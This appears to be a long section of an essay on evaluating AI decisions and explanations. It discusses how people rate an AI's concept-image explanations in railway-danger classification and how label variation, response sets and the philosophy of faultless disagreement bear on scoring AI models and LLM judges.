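One explanation for the weaker effect under disagreement, which Müller anticipated, is that people care less about how the AI reached its decision after it makes a serious error. Another is that a good match is no longer a clear advantage. If the concept images show people walking on tracks and the AI still decides "not dangerous", it has apparently recognised the situation but misjudged the danger. Some participants may give it credit for recognising the situation, while others may find the decision even harder to excuse. Individual ratings did vary more in this case, with a standard deviation of 21.2 points, compared with 8.9 when participants agreed with "dangerous" and saw precise images.

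The rating scale may also have contributed, because a rating that starts at 37 has less room to fall than one that starts at 89. Irrelevant images lowered the rating by 47% when participants agreed and by 56% when they disagreed, so the claim that concept images mattered less under disagreement is true only if the drop is measured in points.

Even so, the interaction is a good argument for sorting by participants' answers. Suppose a researcher decides that "not dangerous" is wrong for a scene, and the averages in the table apply to that scene. Precise images score 18.7 points higher than irrelevant ones among participants who reject the decision, and 36.0 points higher among those who accept it. If a fifth of participants accept the decision, the researcher will find a combined difference of 22.2 points, and if half accept it, 27.4 points. The explanations would appear to have more influence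 on how people rate an AI's errors, but the difference would be larger only because more participants thought the decision was correct.

*The Trade-off Between Precision and Robustness in Explainable AI*, Müller's summary for a conference talk, describes the study's overall preference for precise images over generalised ones. It does not mention that this preference was significant only when participants thought the AI had decided correctly.

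### A larger study with more controlled images

Müller and Klausing examined the preference for precision more systematically, with 59 participants and 128 trials. Participants again judged the AI's decision before they saw the concept images.

The concept images now differed in four features: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction the person was facing, the person's action, and the background. Each feature matched the classified picture in either all five concept images or only two or three. Müller and Klausing made 64 combinations of pictures and showed each with both AI decisions, which gives the 128 trials.

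Müller and Klausing also included agreement in the analysis, but for a different reason. In the earlier study, Müller had expected participants to disagree about danger. Müller and Klausing could cite its finding that ratings depend strongly on whether people agree with the AI. This reason would apply even if all participants viewed danger the same way, because the AI would still make some decisions that they all rejected.

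| Feature | Average rating when it always matched | Average rating when it varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 (not significant) |

The effects of distance and direction were stronger when participants agreed with the AI, as the earlier study would lead one to expect. Müller and Klausing measured the size of these interactions with *partial eta squared*:

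*η*ₚ² = variation due to the effect ÷ (variation due to the effect + unexplained variation)

The value was 0.248 for direction and 0.071 for distance, so agreement changed the effect of direction more clearly than the effect of distance. The evidence for distance was also only moderately strong (p = 0.039). Müller and Klausing reported no such interaction for action or background. They did not give separate averages for agreement and disagreement, so it is unclear how many points the effects gained.

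The two studies support each other, but both used simulated AIs, still pictures and laypeople from a university participant pool. They show that agreement matters to such participants in this kind of task. Railway safety experts might separate the quality of an explanation from the correctness of a decision more strictly, or they might react even more strongly to a decision they considered dangerous.

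### Judging the explanations by a fixed standard

Müller and Klausing let participants decide whether the AI was right about danger, but not what counted as a good explanation. All the pictures came from a railway testing facility, where the background had no bearing on danger. If an AI's concept images all had the same background, the AI had apparently relied on something irrelevant and might fail at another location. Müller and Klausing therefore thought participants should have given higher ratings when the background varied.

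Most participants did not prefer varied backgrounds. The average ratings of 40 participants differed by less than five points between matching and varied backgrounds, another 14 preferred matching backgrounds, and only five preferred varied ones, even though an instruction video had explained why concept images could be too similar. In some conditions, matching backgrounds raised the ratings. One example was when both distance and direction were wrong in the images, so that the AI seemed to use the background instead of the features that mattered.

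Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have replaced a hard question with an easier one, which psychologists call *substitution bias*. They may have checked whether the pictures had the relevant things in common, instead of attempting the harder task of working out how the AI represents a scene. They would then have ignored the background because it was irrelevant to danger, and so failed to notice that the AI had not ignored it.

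Researchers can therefore use participants' answers for one question and a fixed standard for another in the same study. Sorting by agreement helped explain the ratings. The fixed standard let Müller and Klausing conclude that participants had overlooked a flaw, which they could not have learned by asking participants whether the explanation was good.

### Finding out whether the participants were right

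Neither study had such a standard for the decisions about danger, and the design of the concept-image study makes it especially hard to recover one from agreement. Each of the six scenes appeared in five trials with the decision "dangerous" and in five with "not dangerous". Whatever reference answer a researcher chose for each scene, the AI would be right in five of that scene's ten trials, and so in 30 of the 60 altogether.

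Participants' agreement would have the same property. Someone who consistently called people on the tracks dangerous and people on platform benches safe would agree with the AI in 30 trials, and so would someone who consistently gave the opposite answers. If both rated the AI at 80 when they agreed and 30 when they disagreed, their averages would be identical after sorting. No one could tell from those figures which of them might make a competent safety auditor and which a dangerous one.

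Studies with known answers can make this distinction. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) also asks participants whether an AI's answer is correct, but it shows each participant four correct and four incorrect answers, so researchers can count how many incorrect answers each participant accepts. Honeycutt and colleagues used their known answers to check the participants, and excluded four of the original 111 because they had recognised less than 75% of the face detector's correct results or less than 75% of its errors. Müller could not have excluded people for misjudging danger without first deciding which scenes were dangerous.

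A yes-or-no answer also may not show what a participant believes. Several participants in the study by Papenmeier and colleagues said they accepted a label when they were unsure, and their behaviour is consistent with this. One classifier mislabelled eight of the ten sentences that were nearly impossible to classify, yet participants accepted 67% of its labels for those sentences. If they had made up their own minds first, they would probably have agreed with the classifier about half the time.

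Müller's participants also had only two buttons, so "correct decision" could mean that they were certain or that they saw no strong reason to object. Someone who could not tell whether the walker had noticed the train might have given the AI the benefit of the doubt. Asking participants after each decision how confident they were would help to separate these cases and to test whether people rate the AI lower when they accept its decisions hesitantly.

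Researchers could start comparing participants' answers with a fixed standard without running a new experiment, because Müller has made the pictures and responses public. They could apply a rule to the pictures, such as that anyone inside the train's profile is in danger, and count how often participants accepted "not dangerous" for a person inside it. They could then test whether those participants rated the AI as highly as participants who had accepted a decision that was correct under the rule.

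## The view that more than one answer can be correct

Sorting decisions by participants' own answers still assumes that each participant has only one answer. Someone looking at the walker on the track may find both "dangerous" and "not dangerous" reasonable, because the picture does not show whether the walker has noticed the train. A study with two buttons records only the answer this person presses.

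If several answers can be correct, and a rater finds two of them reasonable, both should count. If researchers instead make each rater pick one answer and treat the majority's pick as correct, they discard each rater's other reasonable answer and then the minority's picks. An AI that gives one of the discarded answers is marked wrong, even if most raters would have accepted it.

An image of a digit can lack a single correct label. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) asked 480 people to label images from two collections. One was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, where the label is the digit that the writer wrote. The other contained images that a program made by blending two digits. Nobody wrote the blends, so no writer's intention can settle whether a blend of a 4 and a 9 is a 4. The raters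 were unanimous on about 60% of the MNIST images but only 19% of the blends.

### Keeping the disagreement

*Label variation* means differences between the answers people give to the same item, whatever the cause. Researchers have usually treated it as noise and removed it by *majority vote*, which makes the most common answer the reference answer. *Perspectivism* is the practice of keeping raters' different answers instead of merging them. Its supporters think label variation often reflects "meaningful differences in how people interpret the same input", as Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) put it in *In the Eye of the Beholder*. Barbara Plank, one of these supporters, had already put "problem" in quotation marks in the title of a 2022 paper on label variation.

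The simplest way to preserve raters' disagreement is to use a *soft label*, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If six raters choose "dangerous" and four choose "not dangerous", a majority vote gives "dangerous", while the soft label gives 60% "dangerous" and 40% "not dangerous".

Pavlovic and colleagues tested whether the extra information is useful. They trained three kinds of small image classifier on the new raters' answers, once with majority labels and once with soft labels. The most common answer for each image was the same in both sets of labels, so only the spread of answers could make a difference. On the MNIST digits that raters disagreed about, the classifiers were between 0.9 and 3.9 percentage points more accurate with soft labels when an "unsure" counted half as much as a "yes". The benefit was larger for calibration, which here means how closely a classifier's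 probabilities matched the spread of human answers.

This is good evidence that majority votes discard useful information, but it doesn't show that several answers were correct. The writer of each MNIST digit meant one particular number. Disagreement among readers can still be informative, because it shows which digits are hard to read.

Perspectivists can also keep the majority vote for questions that people mostly agree on. Ruiz, Agustoslu and Schwemmer (2025), in *Rethinking Ground Truth*, tested AI models on 300 TikTok posts related to a German state election. They measured agreement among raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raters largely agreed on whether a post was political (0.81), so the models had to match the majority answer. Raters agreed much less on whether a post was intolerant (0.48), so the models had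 to match the spread of answers.

The largest Qwen model identified political posts better than the medium-sized one, scoring 0.95 against 0.83 on a scale where 1 is perfect. On intolerance, the medium-sized model came closer to the raters, with an average squared error of 0.12 against 0.20. Ruiz and colleagues conclude that tests based only on consensus can overstate what models can do. However, they did not score the models against a majority vote on intolerance, so the ranking may have reversed because the question changed rather than because the scoring did.

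### How a response set becomes a forced choice

A soft label keeps the minority's answers, but usually only one answer from each rater. Guerdan and colleagues go further and ask each rater for a *response set*, all the answers the rater considers reasonable for an item. They developed the method for cases where a large language model (LLM) rates another AI's output in place of people, as a "judge". Evaluators usually check such a judge by comparing its ratings with human ones, but the comparison can mislead if the items have *rating indeterminacy*, meaning that more than one answer is reasonable under the instructions.

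For the walker, a rater can have one of three response sets: only "dangerous", only "not dangerous", or both. If researchers ask for a single answer, which Guerdan and colleagues call a *forced choice*, raters with one reasonable answer give it. Raters with two have to decide between them somehow, perhaps by playing safe. The result is:

share choosing "dangerous" = *a* + *p* × *b*

Here *a* is the share of raters who accept only "dangerous", *b* is the share who accept both answers, and *p* is the probability that someone who accepts both will pick "dangerous". For any number of answers, the general form is

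**o** = **F** **E** **θ**

where **θ** lists the share of raters with each response set, **E** describes mistakes in reporting those sets, **F** gives the probability of each pick from each set, and **o** lists the resulting forced choices.

Researchers who have only the forced choices cannot work out *a* and *b*, because both shares can change while *a* + *p* × *b* stays the same. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if nobody makes mistakes, researchers can recover the response sets from forced choices only when the task is *fully specified*, so that each rater can have just one reasonable answer.

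The model also assumes that everyone with the same response set chooses among those answers in the same way. That may be false for the walker, since a train driver who accepts both answers might choose "dangerous" more often than a student would.

### Ten raters and the walker on the track

Suppose ten raters see the walker. When they have to pick one answer, six choose "dangerous" and four choose "not dangerous". When they can give every reasonable answer, all ten accept "dangerous" and eight also accept "not dangerous".

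| Response set | Raters | Pick "dangerous" | Pick "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only "dangerous" | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Both answers | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Only "not dangerous" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Total* | *10* | *6* | *4* |

An AI's score for this picture depends on how researchers combine the answers:

| Method | What counts as correct | Score for "not dangerous" | Score for "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
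| Majority vote | "Dangerous" | 0 | 1 |
| Spread of forced choices | Each answer, in proportion to the raters who picked it | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Response sets, by share | Each answer, in proportion to the raters who accept it | 0.8 | 1 |
| Response sets, with a threshold | Any answer that at least half the raters accept | 1 | 1 |

The AI that answers "not dangerous" can therefore score anywhere from 0 to 1 with the same ten raters. "Dangerous" never scores lower than "not dangerous", but it leads by a full point under majority vote and by 0.2 points or nothing under response sets.

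The forced choices alone would not show this. If six raters accepted only "dangerous" and four accepted only "not dangerous", the forced choices would still split six to four, but the share accepting "not dangerous" would be 0.4 instead of 0.8. Any number of raters from four to ten could accept "not dangerous" without changing the split.

The method can also change which of two AI judges looks better. Suppose researchers ask judges A and B about the picture many times, both for a single answer and for all reasonable answers.

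| | Picks "dangerous" when forced | Accepts "dangerous" | Accepts "not dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Judge A | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Judge B | 90% | 100% | 80% |

Majority vote cannot separate the judges, because both usually pick "dangerous". Guerdan and colleagues recommend a squared error, which adds up the squared differences between the judge and the raters for each answer:

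- With forced choices, the error is 0 for judge A and 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18 for judge B.
- With response sets, the error is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 for judge A and 0 for judge B.

Judge A looks perfect in the first comparison and clearly worse in the second. If a railway operator wanted a person to review every scene that at least 70% of raters would accept as "dangerous", judge B would send this scene for review and judge A would not.

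### What it costs to choose a judge by forced choices

Guerdan and colleagues looked for such reversals in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial LLMs. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments and the factual consistency of summaries. The researchers asked each LLM repeatedly for a single answer and for all reasonable answers.

The LLMs differed widely in how they chose between reasonable answers. For example, when an LLM picked "not fluent" for a summary, the estimated probability that it would also accept "fluent" ranged from 10% to 53% across LLMs. Two LLMs could therefore accept similar sets of answers as reasonable and still give different answers when forced to pick one.

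Guerdan and colleagues then chose the best judge by various measures of agreement with people and tested how well it did two practical jobs: deciding which outputs to filter out and estimating how common a property was. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by response sets. In the fluency task, one forced-choice measure favoured GPT-3.5 Turbo over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries. (Both models are now old, but the fault lay in the measure used to choose between them.)

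The 31% is a worst case and depends on an assumption about how people answer. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues had to simulate the human response sets. They varied the probability that people who picked one answer would also have accepted the other, using the range they had found among the LLMs. When this probability was low, the best forced-choice measure did almost as well as response sets. The gap became substantial only when it reached about 20–30%. To learn how large the gap usually is, researchers would need to ask real raters for both a forced choice and a response set. A small sample may be enough, because a small set of paired answers recovered most of the benefit in the simulations.

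Guerdan and colleagues prefer to avoid indeterminacy where possible by specifying the task fully. In a separate simulation, one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as three ratings per item on an underspecified task. Researchers could state what to assume about the walker and also add a clearly defined option such as "the picture does not show enough to decide".

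If researchers do want response sets, the wording of the question matters. Pavlovic and colleagues cite survey research in which people told to select all answers that apply tended to choose the first plausible option and give little thought to the rest. In their own study, they therefore asked about each digit separately, with the options "yes", "no" and "unsure". A railway study could similarly ask whether "dangerous" is a reasonable answer and then whether "not dangerous" is.

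Müller's concept-image study used a forced choice, but it paired each kind of scene with both decisions, so the published responses may show how many participants accepted both. Accepting both would not prove that participants considered both reasonable, since they may have gone along with the AI. The response-set method works only with a fixed list of answers, so it cannot replace the study's 0–100 performance ratings.

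### What happens when five people answer again

If many items allow several answers, a new group of raters should often reach a different result from the original group. Riedler and colleagues provide a test with 225 photographs, each paired with a sentence. Raters decided whether the photograph made the sentence definitely true ("entailment"), made it definitely false ("contradiction") or did not settle the matter ("neutral"). Riedler and colleagues took the pairs from an earlier dataset that had given each pair a single label, choosing equal numbers with each label. Five people then labelled every pair again.

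| Original label | New majority gave the same label | New majority chose "neutral" instead |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | 82.67% (62 of 75) | 14.67% |
| Neutral | 70.67% (53 of 75) | – |
| Entailment | 69.33% (52 of 75) | 22.67% |

Overall, the new majority matched the original label for 167 of the 225 pairs, or 74%. Researchers who scored an AI against the original labels would therefore mark about a quarter of its answers wrong, even if it always agreed with the new majority. Most labels that changed from "entailment" or "contradiction" became "neutral", so people seem to have disagreed mainly about how much evidence makes a sentence definitely true or false.

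The new majorities were often fragile too. The five raters were unanimous on only 92 photographs and split three to two on another 46, where one changed vote would have reversed the result. They reported an average confidence of 4.76 out of 6 on these splits, compared with 5.41 when they were unanimous, so they were not simply guessing.

More information did not reliably settle these disagreements. The same five people judged each sentence first against a written caption and then against the photograph. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement for 63 pairs but increased it for 85. All five said the caption "A man, a gun, and a dog" left open whether a hunter was posing with his dog. After seeing the photograph, two still thought it was open, two said the sentence was false and one said it was true. One rater focused on the man hunting, while others noticed that he was shooting and not posing.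 A video of the walker might also give raters new details to interpret differently, such as a turn of the head.

The 74% should not be taken as typical. Riedler and colleagues chose sentences that an earlier dataset had labelled "neutral" for the written caption, because such cases are especially sensitive to the change from text to pictures. A changed label also doesn't prove that both labels were reasonable, since the first rater may have made a mistake. The digit images suggest that the kind of item matters a great deal. When Pavlovic and colleagues collected new answers, the majority differed from the original label for about 3% of the MNIST digits but about 33% of the blends. (The original labels for the blends came from a program, so part of that difference is between people and machines.)

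### Judging subtle sexism

People may also disagree because they apply different standards to the same facts. Aoyagui, Stemmler and colleagues (2025), in *A Matter of Perspective(s)*, collected 101 scenarios of possible subtle sexism from online forums and asked 104 people whether the scenarios were sexist and why. The researchers did not treat any answer as the ground truth. Participants called the scenario sexist in 53% of the 307 usable responses, called it not sexist in 38%, said it depended in 6% and gave no verdict in 3%.

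In 40% of the scenarios, everyone who judged the scenario reached the same verdict. This may overstate the agreement, because each scenario had only about three usable responses on average, and many had just two. But Aoyagui and colleagues deliberately looked for scenarios open to interpretation, so people would probably agree more often about sexism in general.

The explanations help show why people differed. Some considered the harm to the recipient, while others considered the speaker's intention or drew on their own experience. Two people could agree about what someone said and meant, and still reach opposite verdicts because one judged the remark by its intention and the other by its effect.

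A majority vote would treat one side as mistaken. It would also penalise an AI for saying that the answer depends on the context, because so few people gave that answer. GPT-4, one of the models Aoyagui and colleagues tested, gave such answers 22% of the time. These answers might be evasive, but might also be the most accurate description of a scenario that leaves out the speaker's intention.

### Careless raters and dangerous AIs

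The main objection to this view is that it can excuse too much. A rater who barely looked at the picture could defend either answer as reasonable. If an AI called a person on the track "not dangerous", its makers could point to the eight raters who accepted that answer and say the AI had made no mistake.

Even when several answers are acceptable, others can still be wrong. A 4 and a 9 may both be reasonable labels for a blend of the two digits, but a 1 presumably isn't. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) draws this distinction between errors and "acceptable variation". Researchers can also exclude careless raters without deciding who is right about the disputed items. Pavlovic and colleagues, for example, removed anyone who failed one of three checks with known answers.

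Careless answers are harder to exclude when the task has no agreed answer. Aoyagui and colleagues removed 209 of 516 human responses as nonsensical or incomplete, for example because they gave no reason. They did not judge the quality of the reasons, so they kept the response "hell no because it's true". Removing it would require a standard for good reasons, and people might disagree about that too.

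Response sets also let a rater in a hurry accept every answer. If enough raters do this, almost any AI decision will count as correct. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, raters' mistakes had little effect on which judge came out best by response sets, but mistakes that tended to favour one answer distorted estimates of how common a property was. For example, a safety audit that cleared every scene most raters accepted as "not dangerous" would clear too many if careless raters accepted that answer too readily.

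An auditor can accept that the dangerous AI's answer is reasonable and still refuse to approve the system. For example, an audit could require an AI to answer "dangerous" whenever at least 20% of raters consider that answer reasonable. All ten raters consider it reasonable for the walker, so the AI would fail for answering differently.

Such a rule can be stricter than a majority vote. Suppose that six of ten raters pick "not dangerous" for another picture, but nine of the ten consider "dangerous" a reasonable answer. A majority vote would make "not dangerous" the reference answer and pass an AI that gave it, whereas the 20% rule would fail that AI. The response sets don't determine the 20% figure, so someone has to choose it by weighing the harm of a missed danger against the harm of a false alarm.

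This reply works for audits, but it doesn't show that several answers are *correct*. Raters may consider an answer reasonable only because they lack information. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people looking at the jar of chickpeas might have thought that 300 and 500 were both reasonable guesses, but the jar held 403. Response sets record both guesses without showing whether the raters lacked a fact or the question had no single answer, for example because its wording was too vague. In the case of the walker, at least one fact is missing, namely whether the person has noticed the train. Someone could therefore use response sets to score the AI and still believe that only one of the two answers is correct.

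## Whether a person can be objectively in danger

A participant who says that the walker is in danger is making two judgements at once: how likely the train is to hit the walker, and how likely a collision must be before "danger" is the right word. Written as a rule, the walker is in danger if

P(hit | information) ≥ *t*

Here P(hit | information) is the chance that the train will hit the walker, given certain information, and *t* is the threshold at which that chance counts as danger. The severity of the harm usually matters too, but it is the same for everyone judging this picture.

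Two hypothetical participants, Anna and Ben, both use a threshold of 0.10, so they call a scene dangerous if they would expect the train to hit at least ten out of a hundred people in that position. Anna assumes that the walker has seen the train and puts the chance of being hit at 0.05, while Ben assumes that the walker hasn't seen it and puts the chance at 0.40. Two other participants, Clara and David, agree that the chance is 0.08 but use different thresholds.

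| | Chance of a collision | Threshold | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.05 | 0.10 | Not dangerous |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.10 | Dangerous |
| Clara | 0.08 | 0.05 | Dangerous |
| David | 0.08 | 0.10 | Not dangerous |

A study with two buttons would record the same split for both pairs. But Anna and Ben could settle their disagreement by finding out whether the walker had seen the train, while Clara and David would still have different thresholds no matter how much they learned about the walker.

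### Does the chance have a correct value, and does the threshold?

Whether the walker has seen the train is a matter of fact, so either Anna or Ben has assumed something false. If the picture leaves the matter open, though, both have gone further than their evidence. A more careful participant would combine the two cases. If *q* is the probability that the walker has seen the train, the chance of a collision is

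0.05*q* + 0.40(1 − *q*) = 0.40 − 0.35*q*

When *q* is 0.5, the chance is 0.225, more than twice the threshold. It falls below 0.10 only when *q* is above about 0.86. On these figures, Anna would have to be at least 86% sure that the walker has seen the train, so pointing out that the walker may have seen it is not enough.

The chances of 0.05 and 0.40 can also be right or wrong. In principle, researchers could count how often trains hit people who had noticed them and people who had not. The result would depend on whether they compared the walker with everyone on a track or only with people on a straight stretch in daylight. So a chance has a correct value only once somebody has said what information to use.

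A threshold depends on what somebody will do with the answer. Let *M* be the cost of answering "not dangerous" when the train goes on to hit the person, and *F* the cost of answering "dangerous" when it would have missed. If P is the chance of a collision, "not dangerous" costs P × *M* on average and "dangerous" costs (1 − P) × *F*. The two are equal when

P = *F* / (*F* + *M*)

and using this value as the threshold keeps the average cost as low as possible. David's threshold of 0.10 makes sense if a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and Clara's 0.05 if it is nineteen times as bad.

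Clara and David could both be right if they have different actions in mind. Sounding the horn unnecessarily does little harm, so its threshold can be low, but an unnecessary emergency stop can injure passengers, so its threshold should be higher. If they have the same action in mind and still differ, they disagree about how to weigh a collision against a false alarm, and measuring the scene won't settle which of them is right.

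### Why the outcome does not settle the matter

If the walker steps off the track in time, that is only weak evidence for Anna's estimate over Ben's, because a safe outcome is 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.6 times as likely on hers. A collision would be stronger evidence for Ben's, because it is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 times as likely on his. A safe outcome also doesn't show that the walker was never in danger, since someone who escapes a 40% chance of a collision surely was.

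Records of many similar walkers would easily show whose estimate is more accurate, since Anna expects five collisions in a hundred and Ben expects forty. The same records would not resolve the disagreement between Clara and David, who already agree about the chance of a collision.

People can also be right by luck. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism and Faultless Disagreement*, distinguishes getting an answer wrong from reaching it in a faulty way. Wright's example is the short-sighted cartoon character Mr. Magoo, who may be right that no traffic is coming even though he can't see the crossing clearly. A participant who accepts "not dangerous" without looking at the track is similarly lucky if the walker turns out to be safe. Conversely, a participant can reason carefully from a misleading picture and reach a false answer.

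### Danger given the facts, the picture or a rule

The question "Is this person in danger?" can be about the chance of harm given all the facts at that moment, including the train's speed and what the walker has noticed. Those facts must exclude what happened next, because otherwise every chance would be 0 or 1, and nobody who escaped could have been in danger.

The question can also be about the chance given only what the picture shows, or about whether the scene counts as dangerous under a safety rule, such as one based on the train's profile. These readings can give different answers, in either direction. In this table, the threshold for the first two readings is 0.10, and all the chances are invented.

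| Scene | Given all the facts | Given the picture | Under the profile rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the track has seen the train, but the picture does not show this | Not dangerous (0.05) | Dangerous (0.225) | Dangerous |
| Someone just outside the profile is about to cross without looking, but seems to be standing still | Dangerous (0.40) | Not dangerous (0.06) | Not dangerous |

These answers are compatible because they address different questions, and each suits a different purpose. An accident investigator would want all the facts. An AI that received one picture could fairly be blamed for answering "not dangerous" when the picture left a substantial chance of a collision, but not for failing to know what the walker had seen.

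People can also answer different questions if some judge whether a thing is dangerous and others judge whether a person is unsafe. *Fear beyond danger*, an article about why people feel less afraid when they can handle a situation, makes this distinction. Whether a snake is dangerous is a separate question from whether somebody has it under control. On this account, a train approaching a walker who has seen it is still dangerous, but the walker may not be unsafe. Two participants could therefore agree on every fact and still press different buttons, because one is thinking about the train and the other about the walker's ability to avoid it.

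### The case for saying that one of them is mistaken

Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which A believes something, B believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. This conflicts with the natural thought that when two people answer the same question differently, at least one must be wrong. Kölbel's main examples are matters of taste, such as whether Matisse was a better artist than Picasso, but we can also ask whether disagreements about moral value and probability can be faultless.

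There is a short argument that no disagreement can be faultless. Applied to the walker, it runs as follows:

1. Ben believes that the walker is in danger, and Anna believes that the walker is not.
2. If the walker is in danger, Anna believes something untrue.
3. If the walker is not in danger, Ben believes something untrue.
4. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

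This argument is strong because it assumes so little. Wright gives a version that does not even assume there is a fact of the matter. It shows only that Anna and Ben cannot both be free of mistakes, without implying that either in particular is wrong. Someone who replies that danger is "just a matter of opinion" therefore has to say which step fails.

A person can be mistaken without being at fault in the everyday sense. In *The epistemic account of faultless disagreement*, Hu (2020) argues that in at least some of these cases, one person's belief is false even though both people followed the norms for forming beliefs. This fits the walker well if the question is about all the facts. A participant might see that the walker's head was turned, reasonably conclude that the walker had noticed the train, and still be wrong.

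Kölbel finds such a position puzzling because it implies that one of two people could end up with a false belief even though both have all the relevant evidence and reason without error. This objection is easy to answer in the case of Anna and Ben, because they lack a relevant fact. It is much harder to answer for Clara and David, who have the same evidence and make the same estimate. One of them could be mistaken only if there were a correct threshold that neither could detect.

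### The case for saying that both can be faultless

The simplest way to make both people right is to say that each is talking about their own standard. Clara means "dangerous by my threshold" and David means "not dangerous by mine". MacFarlane (2006), in *Relativism and Disagreement*, objects that the disagreement then disappears. If John says "My name is John" and someone else says "My name is not John", they do not contradict each other. But people who argue about what is delicious, funny or likely think they are contradicting each other.

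MacFarlane also observes how people react to new information. Someone says that the thieves are probably in Mexico by now, and a listener who has heard that they were seen heading north replies that this isn't likely at all. The speaker will normally withdraw the claim, even though it was sensible on the earlier evidence. Similarly, if Anna learned that the walker was wearing headphones and had not turned round, she would probably say "I was wrong" rather than "I was right, given what I knew".

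Relativists try to show that two people can disagree without either being at fault. Kölbel proposes that the same statement can be true from one person's perspective and false from another's, and that people make a mistake only if they believe something untrue from their own. He applies this to probability too. Two people who start with different expectations about the World Cup can properly disagree about whether Brazil will probably win, at least according to those who think probabilities are subjective. MacFarlane argues that a claim's accuracy depends on who assesses it, including their tastes or, for "likely", their information. On this view, Anna would withdraw her answer because she would then be assessing it with better information. The view also gives arguing a purpose, since the discomfort of disagreeing gives people a reason to share what they know.

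Wright argues that relativism cannot make a disagreement both real and faultless. If truth depends on the assessor, Anna and Ben will each correctly assess the other as mistaken, so neither can regard the disagreement as faultless. If truth depends instead on the person who made the judgement, both can be right, but they no longer disagree, just as "it's hot", said in New York, does not contradict "it's cool", said in Scotland. Wright's own solution is alethic pluralism, on which truth consists in different things in different areas of thought. In a later book review, *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, MacFarlane still uses "relativism" only for views on which judgements that really disagree can both be correct, and not merely well supported.

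Even if relativism works for taste, it may not work for danger. Kölbel allows that people can't faultlessly disagree about whether a room contains 25 chairs, and says taste is different because beliefs about it are tied to features that vary between believers. Whether sardines are tasty depends on the person eating them, whereas the chance of a collision depends on the train and the walker, not on the temperament of the person looking at the picture. A more relaxed person could, however, have a higher threshold for calling the walker in danger. Kölbel's explanation therefore supports the possibility of a faultless disagreement between Clara and David much better than one between Anna and Ben.

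### The case for letting suitable judges decide

Danger might instead depend on people's responses without depending on any one person's opinion. Philosophers call such a property *response-dependent*, a term that Yates (2008), in *Response-Dependence*, traces to Mark Johnston. Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, gives the usual form of the definition:

*x* has property P if and only if any being of sort B, presented with *x* under conditions C, would respond in manner R

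For the walker, B might be attentive adults, C a clear view and knowledge of the train's speed, and R wanting the train to brake. This approach is attractive because it allows for error, since someone who barely glanced at the picture would not meet the conditions and so could be wrong about danger. It also explains why the concept of danger is connected to what people care about, and where a threshold might come from if they have never agreed on one.

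A definition can match a property to people's responses without showing that the responses *create* the property. Yates compares "square" with "red". Normal people in good light judge square things to be square, but they are detecting a shape that the things already have. It is more plausible that how things look to people settles which things are red. The chance of a collision is like squareness, because good judges can only detect it.

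If people grew so used to walking on railway tracks that it no longer alarmed them, trains would still kill them. Yates reports a similar objection by Simon Blackburn, that cruelty to animals would not become permissible if everyone came to approve of it. One remedy is to define danger or permissibility by people's actual present responses, so that later changes make no difference. For danger, a more natural remedy is to let people's responses determine only how likely harm must be to count as danger, while the facts determine how likely it is.

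Defining danger by the response of suitable judges can be circular. If "suitable" judges are simply those who judge danger correctly, the definition is true but doesn't explain what danger is. The choice of response can cause the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* explains that a theory of this type can't treat fear as even partly a belief that something is dangerous, because the danger would then explain why the fear was correct, while the theory needs the correctness of the fear to explain the danger.

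The greatest difficulty is that suitable judges may respond differently. Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, defines values roughly as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, then has to ask who "we" are. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the lack of a common response a recurring problem for such theories. Clara and David may both be attentive, well-informed adults. If so, a definition that requires every suitable judge to respond in the same way implies that the scene is not dangerous, which would make David right simply because he and Clara disagree.

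If people agree on the information but disagree about the chance of harm, the argument that someone is mistaken is convincing. If they disagree about the threshold for danger, faultless disagreement and response-dependence are more plausible, unless they have agreed on a purpose that one threshold serves better than another.

### Missing context and unclear lines

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes *ambiguous* tasks, whose instructions leave out context needed to work out what the speaker intends, from *vague* tasks, which rely on a poorly defined concept, such as "stereotype". "Is the person in danger?" is ambiguous because it does not specify whether to go by the picture or by a rule, or what to assume about the walker's awareness. It is also vague because it gives no threshold for danger.

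Context can remove the ambiguity without removing the vagueness. A participant may know the train's speed and everything the walker has seen, estimate the chance of a collision at 8%, and still not know whether to call that danger. Vagueness is also different from Clara and David's disagreement, because each of them has a definite threshold and most people probably don't. Most people would call a 40% chance dangerous and a one-in-a-million chance not dangerous, but could not say where in between danger begins.

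When some scenes could reasonably be judged either way, researchers can report an AI's accuracy as a range instead of a single score. Suppose 70 of 100 scenes have a clear answer and the AI gets 63 of these right. If the other 30 could go either way, its accuracy is between 63% and 93%, depending on how researchers score them. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* offers ways to calculate informative ranges when researchers have only partial information about which items are indeterminate.

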